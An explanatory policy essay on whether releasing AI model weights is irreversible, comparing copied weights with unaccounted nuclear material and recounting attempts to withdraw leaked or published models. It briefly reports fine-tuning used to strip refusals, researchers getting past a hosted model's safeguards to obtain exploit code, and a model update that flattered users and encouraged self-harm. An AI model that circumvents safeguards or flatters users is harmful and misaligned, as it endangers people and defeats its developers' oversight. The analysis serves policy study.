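# Published AI model weights as a point of no return for limits on AI capabilities

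## What model weights are and what it means to call their release irreversible

An artificial intelligence model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. In training, the developer runs the model on a huge number of examples while a program adjusts the weights, a little at a time, until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. For a language model, the examples amount to trillions of tokens (short pieces of text), according to a July 2024 report on models with widely available weights from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on communications policy. Anyone who has the finished weights, suitable hardware and a program that combines the weights in the right order can run the model without the developer's help.

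The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the model's weights costs about as much as copying any other large file. Many researchers and some public bodies therefore regard publishing a powerful model's weights as irreversible. Nuclear arms control had passed a similar point by 1955, because hidden stocks of plutonium and uranium had made full accounting impossible. Whether publication also ends all limits on what people can do with the model is a harder question, and answering it requires defining some terms first.

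### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model stays on the computers of its developer or the developer's chosen partners, and everyone else uses it over a network. Hosted models differ in how much access they give users. Bengio and colleagues list the image generator Midjourney v7 as a model people can reach only through its own application, Claude 4 as one that other companies' software can call directly, and GPT-5 as one that customers can also train further without receiving the weights. In all these cases the developer can watch for misuse, close an account, fix a fault for every user at once, or switch the model off.

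An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not its training data and code are public. DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4 are examples. Journalists and companies often call such models "open source", but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that most of these releases leave out the training data or the full code, so nobody could rebuild the model from scratch. This distinction matters less for control than for transparency, because a person needs only the weights to reuse or alter a model.

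The frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given date. The lag is the time between a hosted model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. Bengio and colleagues put the lag at less than a year.

Anyone who has a model's weights can change them by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small amount of data. NTIA observed that fine-tuning takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch, and that the gap would probably widen. A hospital can fine-tune a model to take medical notes, and someone else can use the same method to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes someone who holds the weights to restore a capability that the developer removed or blocked.

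Quantization means storing each weight with fewer bits, so that the model needs less memory, usually at some cost in accuracy.

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. It requires no access to the weights, so hosted models are exposed to it too. In July 2026 senior US officials accused Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, of distilling American models. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, a newsletter issue from the same month, cautioned that nobody knew how much of the ability of Moonshot's model came from distillation and how much came from the company's own work.

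Inference compute is the computing power needed to run a trained model. More users and longer tasks require more of it. It also affects the quality of the answers. Bengio and colleagues describe large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science when a model uses more computing power on intermediate steps before giving a final answer. The same weights file can therefore do more for an owner with a data centre than for an owner with one machine.

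### The size of the object

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was a hosted model for eleven days before it became an open-weight one. The company announced it on 16 July 2026, a date that Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) and The Wire China (2026) confirm. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), conceded that the model trailed two hosted American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and promised the full weights by 27 July. They appeared that day on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), an entry on a software developer's blog. A news report from the next morning, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026), gives the same date.

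K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot stores most of them in a format that uses 4 bits for each. The size follows (arithmetic):

2.8 trillion weights × 4 bits = 11.2 trillion bits

11.2 trillion bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 trillion bytes, or about 1.4 terabytes

The files on Hugging Face are a little larger, at 1.56 terabytes by Willison's account, because Moonshot keeps a minority of the weights at higher precision. *Kimi K3 GGUF*, by hudabey, a volunteer who converted the files to another format, reports that 2.72 trillion of the weights use 4 bits. Those weights take up 1.36 terabytes, and the remaining 0.08 trillion, at 16 bits each, add about 0.16 terabytes (arithmetic). Scaling factors that the 4-bit format stores alongside the weights account for most of the rest.

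The full Kimi K3 weights fit on a two-terabyte drive, which any electronics shop sells. Downloading them at one gigabit per second works out to about three and a half hours. Quantization makes the files smaller. Unsloth's *Kimi K3*, a guide to running the model on one's own equipment, offers a nominally 1-bit version of 594 gigabytes, which is 62% smaller than the original and somewhat less accurate.

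To run K3, Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic for AI models, linked by fast connections. That recommendation is for serving many users efficiently, and an owner willing to accept slower output could use fewer. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* called the model far too large for an ordinary PC and predicted that cloud providers and bigger companies would be the first to offer it at scale. On the day of the release, Willison counted seven providers already selling access through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Within hours, a customer with no hardware could therefore rent K3 from a firm other than its developer.

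### Publication, leak and theft

Weights can leave a developer's control in several ways, and the way they leave affects what anyone could do afterwards. When a developer publishes a model deliberately, the release date and version are public, and researchers and governments can examine the same files as everyone else. The developer can also prepare for the release, for instance by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. However, nobody has a list of the people who hold a copy.

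A leak makes weights public without the developer choosing to release them, as happened with one of Meta's language models in March 2023. Leaked copies spread the same way published ones do, but the developer may have had no chance to test the model for public release or to build in safeguards that would survive that release.

A thief who keeps stolen weights private may hold only a handful of copies, and has good reason to keep the number low, because a stolen model is worth more while rivals lack it. In principle, somebody could find and destroy every copy, but the theft may go unnoticed, and then nobody would know to look. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. This is weak reassurance, because a successful thief would try to leave no trace, and because research they cite suggests that AI data centres may be unable to withstand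 the best-resourced attackers.

### What "irreversible" claims

Bengio and colleagues write that open-weight model releases "are irreversible", and Özcan and colleagues likewise write that open-weight models have "no undo button". Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which makes it significantly harder for casual users with bad intentions to get. But a determined person can still get the model if someone has stored it locally or uploaded it elsewhere, so no "wholesale rollback" is possible. A company that hosts its own model can correct a flaw for everyone, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version and hope that people switch. Bengio and colleagues' statement carries some authority because more than 100 experts contributed to their report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory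 panel. However, the conclusion is based on how file copying works, not on a count of attempts to withdraw models.

NTIA had made much the same point in July 2024, writing that developers who publish weights "give up control over and visibility into" what users do. They lose control because they can't withdraw access or moderate use, and they lose visibility because people run the model on their own or rented machines and send nothing back. To show how little a takedown might achieve, NTIA cited the French company Mistral AI, which had released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator who could be asked to remove it.

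NTIA was also more guarded, calling widely released weights "difficult" to un-release. It noted that a model's size matters to legal remedies, since large or heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres. In a comment that NTIA quoted, GitHub added that most things posted on the internet remain obscure, and that a model becomes widely available only if platforms help people find it. That may well be right for an unknown model, but it offers little reassurance about a powerful one, because people will look for it.

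The timing of evidence makes the problem worse. NTIA observed that most research on what models can do uses models already released, so proof of a danger serious enough to justify restrictions might come only after release. If the model is hosted, the developer can still repair it or shut it down. One response is staged release, in which a developer gives access to progressively larger groups and watches for problems at each stage. This delays full release but doesn't make it easier to undo.

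The word "irreversible" covers at least three claims, and they need different evidence.

The narrowest claim is that nobody can recall a model once its weights are published. A recall means removing every copy from use, not just taking down one download page. One surviving copy is enough to defeat a recall, because its owner can make more. Past attempts to withdraw weights provide direct evidence about this claim.

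A separate claim is that if governments agreed nobody should keep a certain model, and every company and ministry declared that it had deleted its copies, no inspector could check those declarations. This resembles NTIA's point that developers give up visibility, but it is broader because it covers copies sitting unused on a drive as well as those in operation.

The broadest claim is that a limit on the capability itself cannot be restored. Capability here means what people can actually do with the model, such as find flaws in software or plan a laboratory procedure. This claim matters most for policy, but the passages on irreversibility in Bengio and colleagues and in NTIA do not establish it, because they are about copies of the weights.

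Even when model weights cannot be recalled, it can still be possible to limit the capability, because using it takes more than a copy of the weights. It also takes inference compute, electricity and, for many purposes, skill and materials. A thousand people may have K3 on a drive, but if using it at the scale that worries a government takes dozens of accelerators, the government can focus on the accelerators, which are expensive, physical and mostly housed by identifiable firms. A regulator could also identify the seven companies that were selling K3 on its first day and order them to stop. Moonshot, too, relies on being able to reach such companies. According to Willison, its licence requires large businesses that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement before they use K3 commercially. A licence is much harder to enforce against users who stay hidden or beyond the reach of a court.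 Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the terms forbade it.

The strength of this argument depends on the harm. A campaign that runs thousands of copies of a model for weeks needs a great deal of hardware, but a person who wants answers to a few dangerous questions could rent enough for an afternoon or wait for a slower machine to produce them. Quantization and cheaper chips also reduce the hardware needed over time. Scarce hardware may therefore still limit one use of a model after it has stopped limiting another.

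Even if a government somehow destroyed every copy of K3, the capability would return as soon as another developer trained a comparable model or distilled one from a hosted system.

One objection is that copies of a published model may last, but they won't matter for long, because newer models will surpass it and people's defences against it will improve.

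## How hidden plutonium and uranium compare with hidden copies of weights

That objection doesn't apply to hidden plutonium. Plutonium-239, the isotope that matters most for bombs, has a half-life of about 24,100 years, so a government that hid a stock of it in 1955 would still have 99.8% of it in 2026. Highly enriched uranium, in which a plant has raised the share of the isotope uranium-235 from the natural 0.7% to as much as 93%, lasts far longer still. Both are fissile materials, which means they can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Governments that wanted to abolish nuclear weapons couldn't wait for hidden material to decay, so they had to account for it.

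By 1955 nobody could check past production closely enough to exclude a hidden stockpile. In its disarmament proposal of 10 May that year, presented in London, the Soviet government acknowledged that inspectors would be unable to detect some ways of secretly making atomic and hydrogen weapons, whatever controls states agreed on. In a United Nations debate on the proposal, a Western delegate welcomed its concessions on troop ceilings and the timing of a weapons ban, but complained that it was vague about the inspecting body's powers. American planners drafted an offer to put production after July 1957 under inspection but leave existing stocks alone. Admiral Radford, the country's most senior military officer, doubted that any inspection system would ever be reliable. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, April 20, 1957*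 (1957), the disarmament adviser Harold Stassen said the Russians were worried that the American position set no limit on making weapons from material already in hand.

### Accounting for American plutonium

Inspectors check a stock of fissile material by material accountancy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, sends people to count fuel assemblies and containers of powder, measure what is in them, and compare the results with the declared figures and the operator's records, as the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International explains. The comparison comes down to two subtractions:

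stock according to the books = production and receipts − recorded removals

inventory difference = stock according to the books − measured stock

Removals are material the owner has exploded, discarded as waste, consumed in reactors, given to someone else or lost to radioactive decay. If every figure were exact and nobody had hidden anything, the inventory difference would be zero.

In 1996 the US Department of Energy published *Plutonium: The First 50 Years*, the first comprehensive account of the plutonium the country had made and used since 1944. *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012) updated the figures through 2009.

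| Tonnes of plutonium | September 1994 | September 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Produced or received | 111.4 | 111.7 |
| Recorded removals | −9.2 | −14.0 |
| Classified transactions and rounding | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Stock according to the books (arithmetic) | 102.3 | 97.8 |
| Measured stock | 99.5 | 95.4 |
| Inventory difference | 2.8 | 2.4 |

Of the 9.2 tonnes of removals up to 1994, nuclear explosions account for 3.4 and waste for another 3.4. Reactors consumed 1.2 tonnes, other countries and private industry received 0.8, and nearly all of the remaining 0.4 decayed. That leaves 2.8 tonnes that the books include and the measurements don't. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that somebody could make a bomb. By that measure:

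2,800 kg ÷ 8 kg = 350 bombs' worth

In *Plutonium Removals*, a chapter of the 1996 account, the department attributes the difference to poor instruments, plutonium stuck inside pipes and machinery, unmeasured spills, and recording and rounding errors. About 68% of the difference arose before the late 1960s, when measurement was cruder, and the contractors who handled the most plutonium had the largest differences, as one would expect from measurement error. The total is no sign that anyone stole 350 bombs' worth, but the department thought it imprudent to dismiss the possibility that a small difference might be theft, and investigated on that basis.

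Later work supports the innocent explanation. Crews closing down the Rocky Flats weapons plant and cleaning up Hanford, a production site, recovered 0.4 tonnes, which reduced the difference to 2.4 tonnes. A new study of the waste that Rocky Flats buried in Idaho between 1954 and 1970 raised the estimate of its plutonium from 333 kilograms to 1,101. For fiscal year 1955, the plant had recorded half a kilogram of plutonium in waste, but the revised figure is 8 kilograms. An inspector relying on the plant's books that year would have been wrong by nearly one bomb's worth. The U.S. Department of Energy expects the Idaho correction to explain most of what is still missing at Rocky Flats. Subtracting that correction would reduce the national difference to about 1.6 tonnes, or some 200 bombs' worth.

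The department was auditing its own material, had access to every site and spent decades on the job. A foreign inspector would have had less access and more reason for suspicion. The 1994 difference was only about 2.5% of all the plutonium the United States had produced or received, but that total was more than 100 tonnes, so 2.5% of it is enough for an arsenal.

### Reconstructing past production

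A government can also falsify its records. Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear Archaeology*, pointed out that people who knew a plant intimately could invent a consistent but false operating history. If the history was stored in computer files, they could alter it without detection. He proposed looking for physical traces of past production instead.

A reactor makes plutonium when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, at a rate of about one gram for each megawatt of power sustained for a day. Some neutrons miss the uranium and hit the permanent parts of the reactor, where they turn ordinary atoms into radioactive ones. If these decay slowly enough, they pile up in proportion to the number of neutrons that have passed through, and a sample from the reactor's core works as a meter that nobody remembered to reset. Fetter wanted atoms that last at least a century, hardly occur in nature, don't escape as gas,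 don't come from the fuel itself and form from slow neutrons. Of the 67 candidates that last long enough and are not natural, ten passed. The most useful were calcium-41 and nickel-59 in graphite, and nickel-59 and nickel-63 in steel. For modest exposures the relation is simple:

N<sub>y</sub> ≈ N<sub>x</sub> × σ × Φ

N<sub>y</sub> is the concentration of the radioactive product, N<sub>x</sub> the original concentration of the atom it came from, σ the likelihood that such an atom absorbs a neutron (expressed as an area), and Φ the number of neutrons that have crossed each square centimetre. Fetter estimated Φ at 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> for a production reactor that had run for forty years at half capacity. The lower figure implies that about 0.4% of the calcium-40 in the graphite would have become calcium-41, an amount a laboratory can measure easily.

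Measurements at several dozen points, together with a computer model of the reactor, would give total plutonium production to within about 10%. For a country that had made 80 kilograms, that error would be about one bomb's worth. For the United States, which produced 103.4 tonnes, it would be over 10 tonnes, or about 1,300 bombs' worth (arithmetic), so the physical evidence would be less precise than the department's own accounts. The method also cannot distinguish neutrons that made plutonium from neutrons that made tritium, a form of hydrogen that is also used in warheads.

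For enriched uranium, Fetter looked to the "tails", the depleted uranium that an enrichment plant leaves behind. A tonne of tails might be left over from making 220 kilograms of reactor fuel or 5.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. The long chain of separation stages needed for weapons-grade material removes more of a rarer isotope, uranium-234, so the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-234 is 10 to 12% higher in its tails than in those from reactor fuel. The amount of uranium-234 in natural ore varies by more than 10% from place to place, so inspectors need to know which ore was used. They also need the tails, which a cheat could hide. This would be hard at American scale, because concealing a tenth of US production of highly enriched uranium would mean hiding 100,000 tons of depleted uranium. Two decades later, in *The Future of Nuclear Archaeology* (2014), Wood, Reid and colleagues were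 still arguing for a programme to develop such techniques.

South Africa offers the best evidence that inspectors can reconstruct past production. It built six nuclear bombs and the uranium core of a seventh, then dismantled them all before accepting full inspections in September 1991. The uranium came from one pilot plant, which produced about 990 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015).

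The IAEA's first check, reported in *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), found an apparent discrepancy in the plant's uranium-235. The managers had thought depleted uranium nearly worthless and had no formal programme to measure it. The inspectors nevertheless found no evidence that South Africa's declared inventory was incomplete. They also visited Vastrap, an air force range in the Kalahari desert, and found no evidence of nuclear testing there, although South Africa had sunk two test shafts at the site in the 1970s before abandoning it. South Africa's president announced the former weapons programme only in March 1993, about six months after the inspectors reported.

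The inspector who estimated the plant's output describes the work in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a video series from PNNL, an American national laboratory. He couldn't balance the uranium-235, because nearly all of it was in the tails. Instead, he used fifteen years of operating records to rebuild the plant's history, estimate the losses and work out how much highly enriched uranium it could reasonably have made. He learned what South Africa had declared only after he had given his own figure. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reported that the discrepancy at the pilot plant had shrunk substantially and that the plant's possible output was consistent with the declaration.

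The result is impressive, but the conditions were unusually good. South Africa wanted the inspectors to succeed and lent them the scientists who understood the plant's peculiar chemical losses. The inspector thought his team would have had no chance without this help. The records survived by luck, since safeguards agreements require operators to keep them for only five years. The programme was also tiny by American standards. The 2.8 tonnes of plutonium unaccounted for in US records in 1994 weigh nearly three times as much as all the highly enriched uranium South Africa ever made. Even a finding of consistency does not rule out a small hidden quantity.

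### The two objects side by side

| Property | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of making more | Every extra kilogram needs raw material and time in a reactor or enrichment plant | About the same as copying any large file |
| Size | 8 kg of plutonium metal fills less than half a litre | About 1.6 terabytes for Kimi K3, which fits on one drive |
| Physical signature | Radiation from the material; waste, particles and altered reactor parts from producing it | A stored copy looks like any other data; training and heavy use draw a lot of power |
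| Does the hidden quantity matter? | Yes, because each bomb needs several kilograms | Hardly, because one copy can supply any number |
| Lifetime | Half-life of about 24,100 years for plutonium-239 and 12.3 years for the tritium in warheads | Indefinite, if somebody recopies the file before the drive fails |
| What else a user needs | A bomb design, a workshop and a means of delivery | Published software, inference compute and, for many purposes, skill and materials |

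Tritium makes many warheads more powerful, but it decays quickly. Less than 2% of a stock stored in 1955 would remain in 2026 (calculated from tritium's half-life), so a government hiding warheads that use tritium has to keep replenishing it. South Africa's bombs did not use tritium, and plutonium stored on its own does not need replenishing. A weights file needs very little upkeep, although it may become less important as newer models surpass it.

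The difference that causes inspectors the most trouble is that weights can be copied. Material accountancy works because a stock of plutonium does not grow in storage. Whatever a country made must still exist or have gone somewhere, so an inspector can subtract the amount found from the amount produced and investigate the remainder. Copying a file uses up nothing and leaves the original unchanged. No figure for copies produced exists to compare with the copies an inspector finds, so nobody can calculate an inventory difference for weights.

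A careful audit may reveal that plutonium has been stolen, because the owner has less of it than before. A thief who copies weights leaves the developer's own copy in place, so the only evidence may be a record of the transfer. Fetter's warning about computer files applies to that record too.

Nuclear archaeology has a partial counterpart in AI. Training a large model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so inspectors might be able to infer from power bills and chip purchases whether a company had trained one, much as the inspector in South Africa worked from operating records. But they would learn nothing about how many copies of the model exist now, because copying leaves no residue comparable to the tails, or depleted uranium, left by enrichment.

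Inspectors can also tolerate less error with weights than with plutonium, which clearly makes weights harder to control in this respect. If a country hides 1,000 warheads and inspectors find 990, the remaining ten are still terrible weapons, but the country can no longer fight the war it had planned. Finding 990 of 1,000 hidden copies of Kimi K3 would achieve almost nothing, because one remaining copy is enough to defeat a recall.

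Hidden copies of published weights are less alarming than hidden warheads in another respect. Fetter (1998), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, lists the usual reasons for thinking that nobody could verify a world without nuclear weapons: warheads are small and hard to find, a handful would give one country enormous advantages over rivals who had none, and no treaty can abolish the knowledge of how to build more. The advantage over rivals is what makes a hidden stockpile so alarming, and it is missing when weights are public. A government that secretly downloads K3 has the same file as one that downloads it openly, so any lead comes from having more accelerators. The other side can also study the same model and test its own systems against it, which nobody can do with a rival's secret bomb.

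This symmetry would weaken if governments agreed to delete a model. Honest governments would give up their copies and a cheat would keep one, as disarmament negotiators feared would happen with nuclear material. The cheat's advantage would probably be smaller than a nuclear one, because the others would already know what the model could do and could get it back from anyone who still had a copy. Symmetry between governments also doesn't protect against individuals, since a person who wants help with a poison doesn't need an advantage over anyone else.

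Weights that one government has stolen and kept to itself are a closer match for the hidden stockpile of 1955. The holder is a state, the other side may not know about the copy, and most rivals don't have an equivalent. There may also be few copies to find. But the parallel is imperfect because the developer still has the model. A government that steals the leading company's weights only catches up with that company, while a country with the only hidden bombs in a disarmed world would have a monopoly.

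Fetter's point about knowledge applies to weights too, since another developer could train a comparable model. Rebuilding a bomb or a model takes large, expensive facilities, which are much easier to find than a half-litre of metal or a drive.

### Lessons from nuclear verification for AI treaties

The most thorough study of what AI negotiators might learn from nuclear inspectors, Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), focuses on those facilities. It reviews three groups of agreements: those that stop countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, those in which Washington and Moscow limited their own, and those that ban nuclear tests. Baker, then at Stanford, did most of the research as a contractor with OpenAI's policy team.

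The record is better than the story of 1955 might suggest. In each group, the strongest inspection system that countries widely adopted has had no known major failure. Earlier, weaker systems did fail. IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites but missed the government's pursuit of a bomb in neighbouring buildings. Its discovery in 1991 persuaded governments to let the agency also look for undeclared sites. The lack of known failures under the strongest systems calls for some caution, since a country that cheated successfully would not appear in the record, and Baker counts only a few known attempts at serious violations under those systems.

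From the 1970s, Washington and Moscow limited things they could count, such as missile launchers and deployed warheads, instead of trying to work out how much fissile material each might have hidden. The closest equivalent in AI would be a limit on computing hardware.

Baker considers treaties that set rules for training large models on industrial quantities of specialised chips. Each chip would carry a mechanism that helps inspectors check what the chip has done, such as a log that reveals tampering. Inspectors would confirm that the chips were where their owners said and that the mechanisms still worked. Three kinds of objection seem likely, and Baker finds a nuclear precedent for each.

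Companies and governments will worry that inspections could expose their secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same worry about their missiles but still let each other's inspectors see them up close. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the host country opened the front of a missile but draped a soft cover over the contents, so that inspectors could count the warheads without learning their design. Inspectors of AI systems would need a technical equivalent of the cover, which was still a research problem in 2023.

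Baker roughly calculates that inspecting data centres for compliance would cost about as much as countries already accept for nuclear inspections, or less. This assumes that the rules cover only training that uses very large amounts of computing power, and that ordinary consumer chips can't be used to get around them. The chips themselves might also become slower or more expensive, which Baker leaves to future research.

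The last obstacle is that no such inspections have ever taken place, so they have no legal authority or established practice behind them. Nuclear inspections began in the same position. The IAEA started with research reactors, extended its checks to all declared sites during the 1960s, and began looking for secret sites only after Iraq's hidden nuclear weapons program was discovered. The United States and the Soviet Union tried on-site inspection on medium-range missiles before allowing it for long-range missiles, which mattered more to them. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system that governments can strengthen quickly once they have the political will, and developing the privacy-preserving methods in the meantime.

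Baker acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Enrichment plants shed distinctive particles that inspectors can detect at some distance, and AI has no obvious equivalent. Nuclear inspectors have never had to judge compliance from limited access to software. Governments agreed to nuclear inspections after seeing what the weapons did, while some of the dangers of AI remain speculative. But advanced chips are easier to monitor than uranium in one respect, because a handful of firms dominate their production, whereas uranium comes from many places.

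The argument is persuasive about training, but it helps little with weights that are already public. Governments could use the inspections Baker describes to learn whether someone was training a new model in breach of an agreement. The inspections could not find a copy of an old model on a drive in a cupboard, just as counting launchers could not reveal a few kilograms of plutonium in a warehouse. Nuclear inspectors also earned their good record mostly by checking declared material, deployed weapons and tests. When they had to reconstruct past production in South Africa, the government cooperated fully.

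This analogy can help identify the properties that make an object hard to verify. It can also show that governments have for decades tolerated a stock of nuclear material they couldn't verify while keeping some other limits. It can't provide a figure for weights comparable to the 2.8 tonnes, because that figure came from weighing plutonium at particular plants. It also can't settle whether anyone could recall a particular model, since that depends on who downloaded it and what they did with the file. The best evidence on recall comes from developers who have tried to take their weights back.

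## What happened when published or leaked weights were withdrawn

In March 2023 Meta became the first large technology company to lose control of a model's weights. On 24 February it had offered LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights each, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, users soon put the models on GitHub and Hugging Face too, and Meta filed takedown requests.

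Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes one of the takedown requests, which called a GitHub user's copy of LLaMA an infringement of Meta's copyright. That copy went offline. Such requests work on websites because their operators can delete files and want to avoid lawsuits. Torrents have no such operator, and CyberScoop reported within days that anyone could easily get LLaMA through various torrents. Someone proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's GitHub page. Meta later had less reason to pursue the remaining copies because it began publishing the weights of newer Llama models itself.

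### Other attempts to take weights back

Microsoft acted much faster with WizardLM-2, a language model that its researchers published in April 2024. They deleted it a few hours later because they had forgotten to run toxicity testing, which checks whether a model produces abusive or offensive text. By then several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. At one gigabit per second, a 50-gigabyte model takes less than seven minutes to download, so a developer would have to notice the mistake within minutes to withdraw the model before anyone had a copy.

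Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images from written descriptions, had been public for much longer when it was withdrawn. Researchers at Stanford had reported images of child sexual abuse in LAION, the image collection used to train the model. In August 2024 David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, urged the withdrawal of models that could still produce such images. Runway ML, the New York company that offered the model on Hugging Face, removed it that month. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway did not mention abuse images but referred to a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining.

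Journalists at IEEE Spectrum checked at the time and found Stable Diffusion 1.5 gone from Hugging Face, but Civitai, another site for sharing image models, still offered it, along with hundreds of derivatives (models that other people made by modifying the original). By 7 September, it was back on Hugging Face under a different account. In November 2025 the account's page, *SD v1.5 community*, listed 2.36 million downloads for that copy and 476,000 for a variant that fills in missing parts of pictures. A month later, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* cited the model as a cautionary tale because it still circulated widely.

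The French company Mistral made little effort to withdraw a language model that leaked in January 2024. Around 28 January, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the model to Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. Users soon noticed that it came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on at least one benchmark. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked a quantized, watermarked version of an old Mistral model, VentureBeat reported. Mensch proposed an edit to the model's page with the note "Might consider attribution", but didn't demand the model's removal. The files, posted as *miqu-1-70b*, were still on the original page in April 2025.

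Users modified the leaked model as it spread, though this case can't show whether a takedown would have worked. The leaker posted only quantized files, of 25.5 to 48.8 gigabytes. Within days another user had converted them into an unquantized version that others could fine-tune more easily. A third user built a larger model from that version, with 103 billion weights instead of 70 billion. The larger model's page, wolfram's *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, was still online in August 2026, with a mock warning that the model contains leaked weights and that nobody should use it.

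In May 2025 the website Civitai announced that it would ban image models that reproduce real people, after pressure from its payment processors. It gave uploaders a short period before removal, which was fair to its users but also gave archivists a deadline to work towards. 404 Media found that users organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and moved about 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Hundreds of people were still looking for removed models and uploading them again when the story appeared. More than a week later the models were still up, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

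### Withdrawing a hosted model

OpenAI had a much easier time withdrawing its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, a language model that OpenAI cannot take back because it published the weights.

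The suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 was a harder test, because a government ordered it and the developer disagreed. Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model.

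Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The company objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". This was a recall only in a loose sense, because Anthropic kept the weights and could switch the models back on.

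The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests than before. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had also confirmed that the controls were lifted.

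Anthropic argued throughout that the reported weakness was minor. If it was right, the shutdown was a mistake that the government could correct in less than three weeks. If the government was right, it stopped a dangerous service within hours of deciding to, and users got a safer version back. Neither correction is possible with open weights. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, people would probably have copied them before the directive arrived three days later, since they copied WizardLM-2 within hours.

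Even so, suspending the product did not necessarily make the ability unavailable. Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in the Amazon report and found that several could identify them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. All the models it tested could also write the code to exploit the single flaw. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, anyone could have repeated the Amazon researchers' work with another model that week.

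Hosted models can also leak, in the weaker sense that people use them without permission. This happened in April 2026 with an earlier Mythos model, which Anthropic had limited to about 40 companies. A security executive told Fortune that thousands of people at those companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. But a developer can cut off an intruder's access to a hosted model, which it can't do once someone has copied the weights.

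### Why downloads don't show how many people have a model

Anyone planning a recall would want to know how many people hold a copy, but the closest published figures are download counts. gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote, apparently in 2025. Download counts can exceed the number of people who have the model, because a company that rents a fresh machine for each job may download the same files every time, and so may an automated software test.

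The count can also be too low. One download can supply any number of people through a torrent, an office server or a drive that someone lends to a friend, and Hugging Face sees none of those copies. Nor does it see anyone delete a copy. What a government would need to know is:

holders today = everyone who ever received a copy − everyone who has since deleted all their copies

A download page gives neither number, and adding up the monthly figures doesn't help, because the same people and machines return. Download counts are a better measure of current interest. The larger model built from the Mistral leak had 28 downloads in the month before August 2026, while the restored Stable Diffusion 1.5 was listed with 2.36 million nine months earlier. The Mistral model's files were still on a public website, so it was not close to disappearing. Few people wanted it because better models were available.

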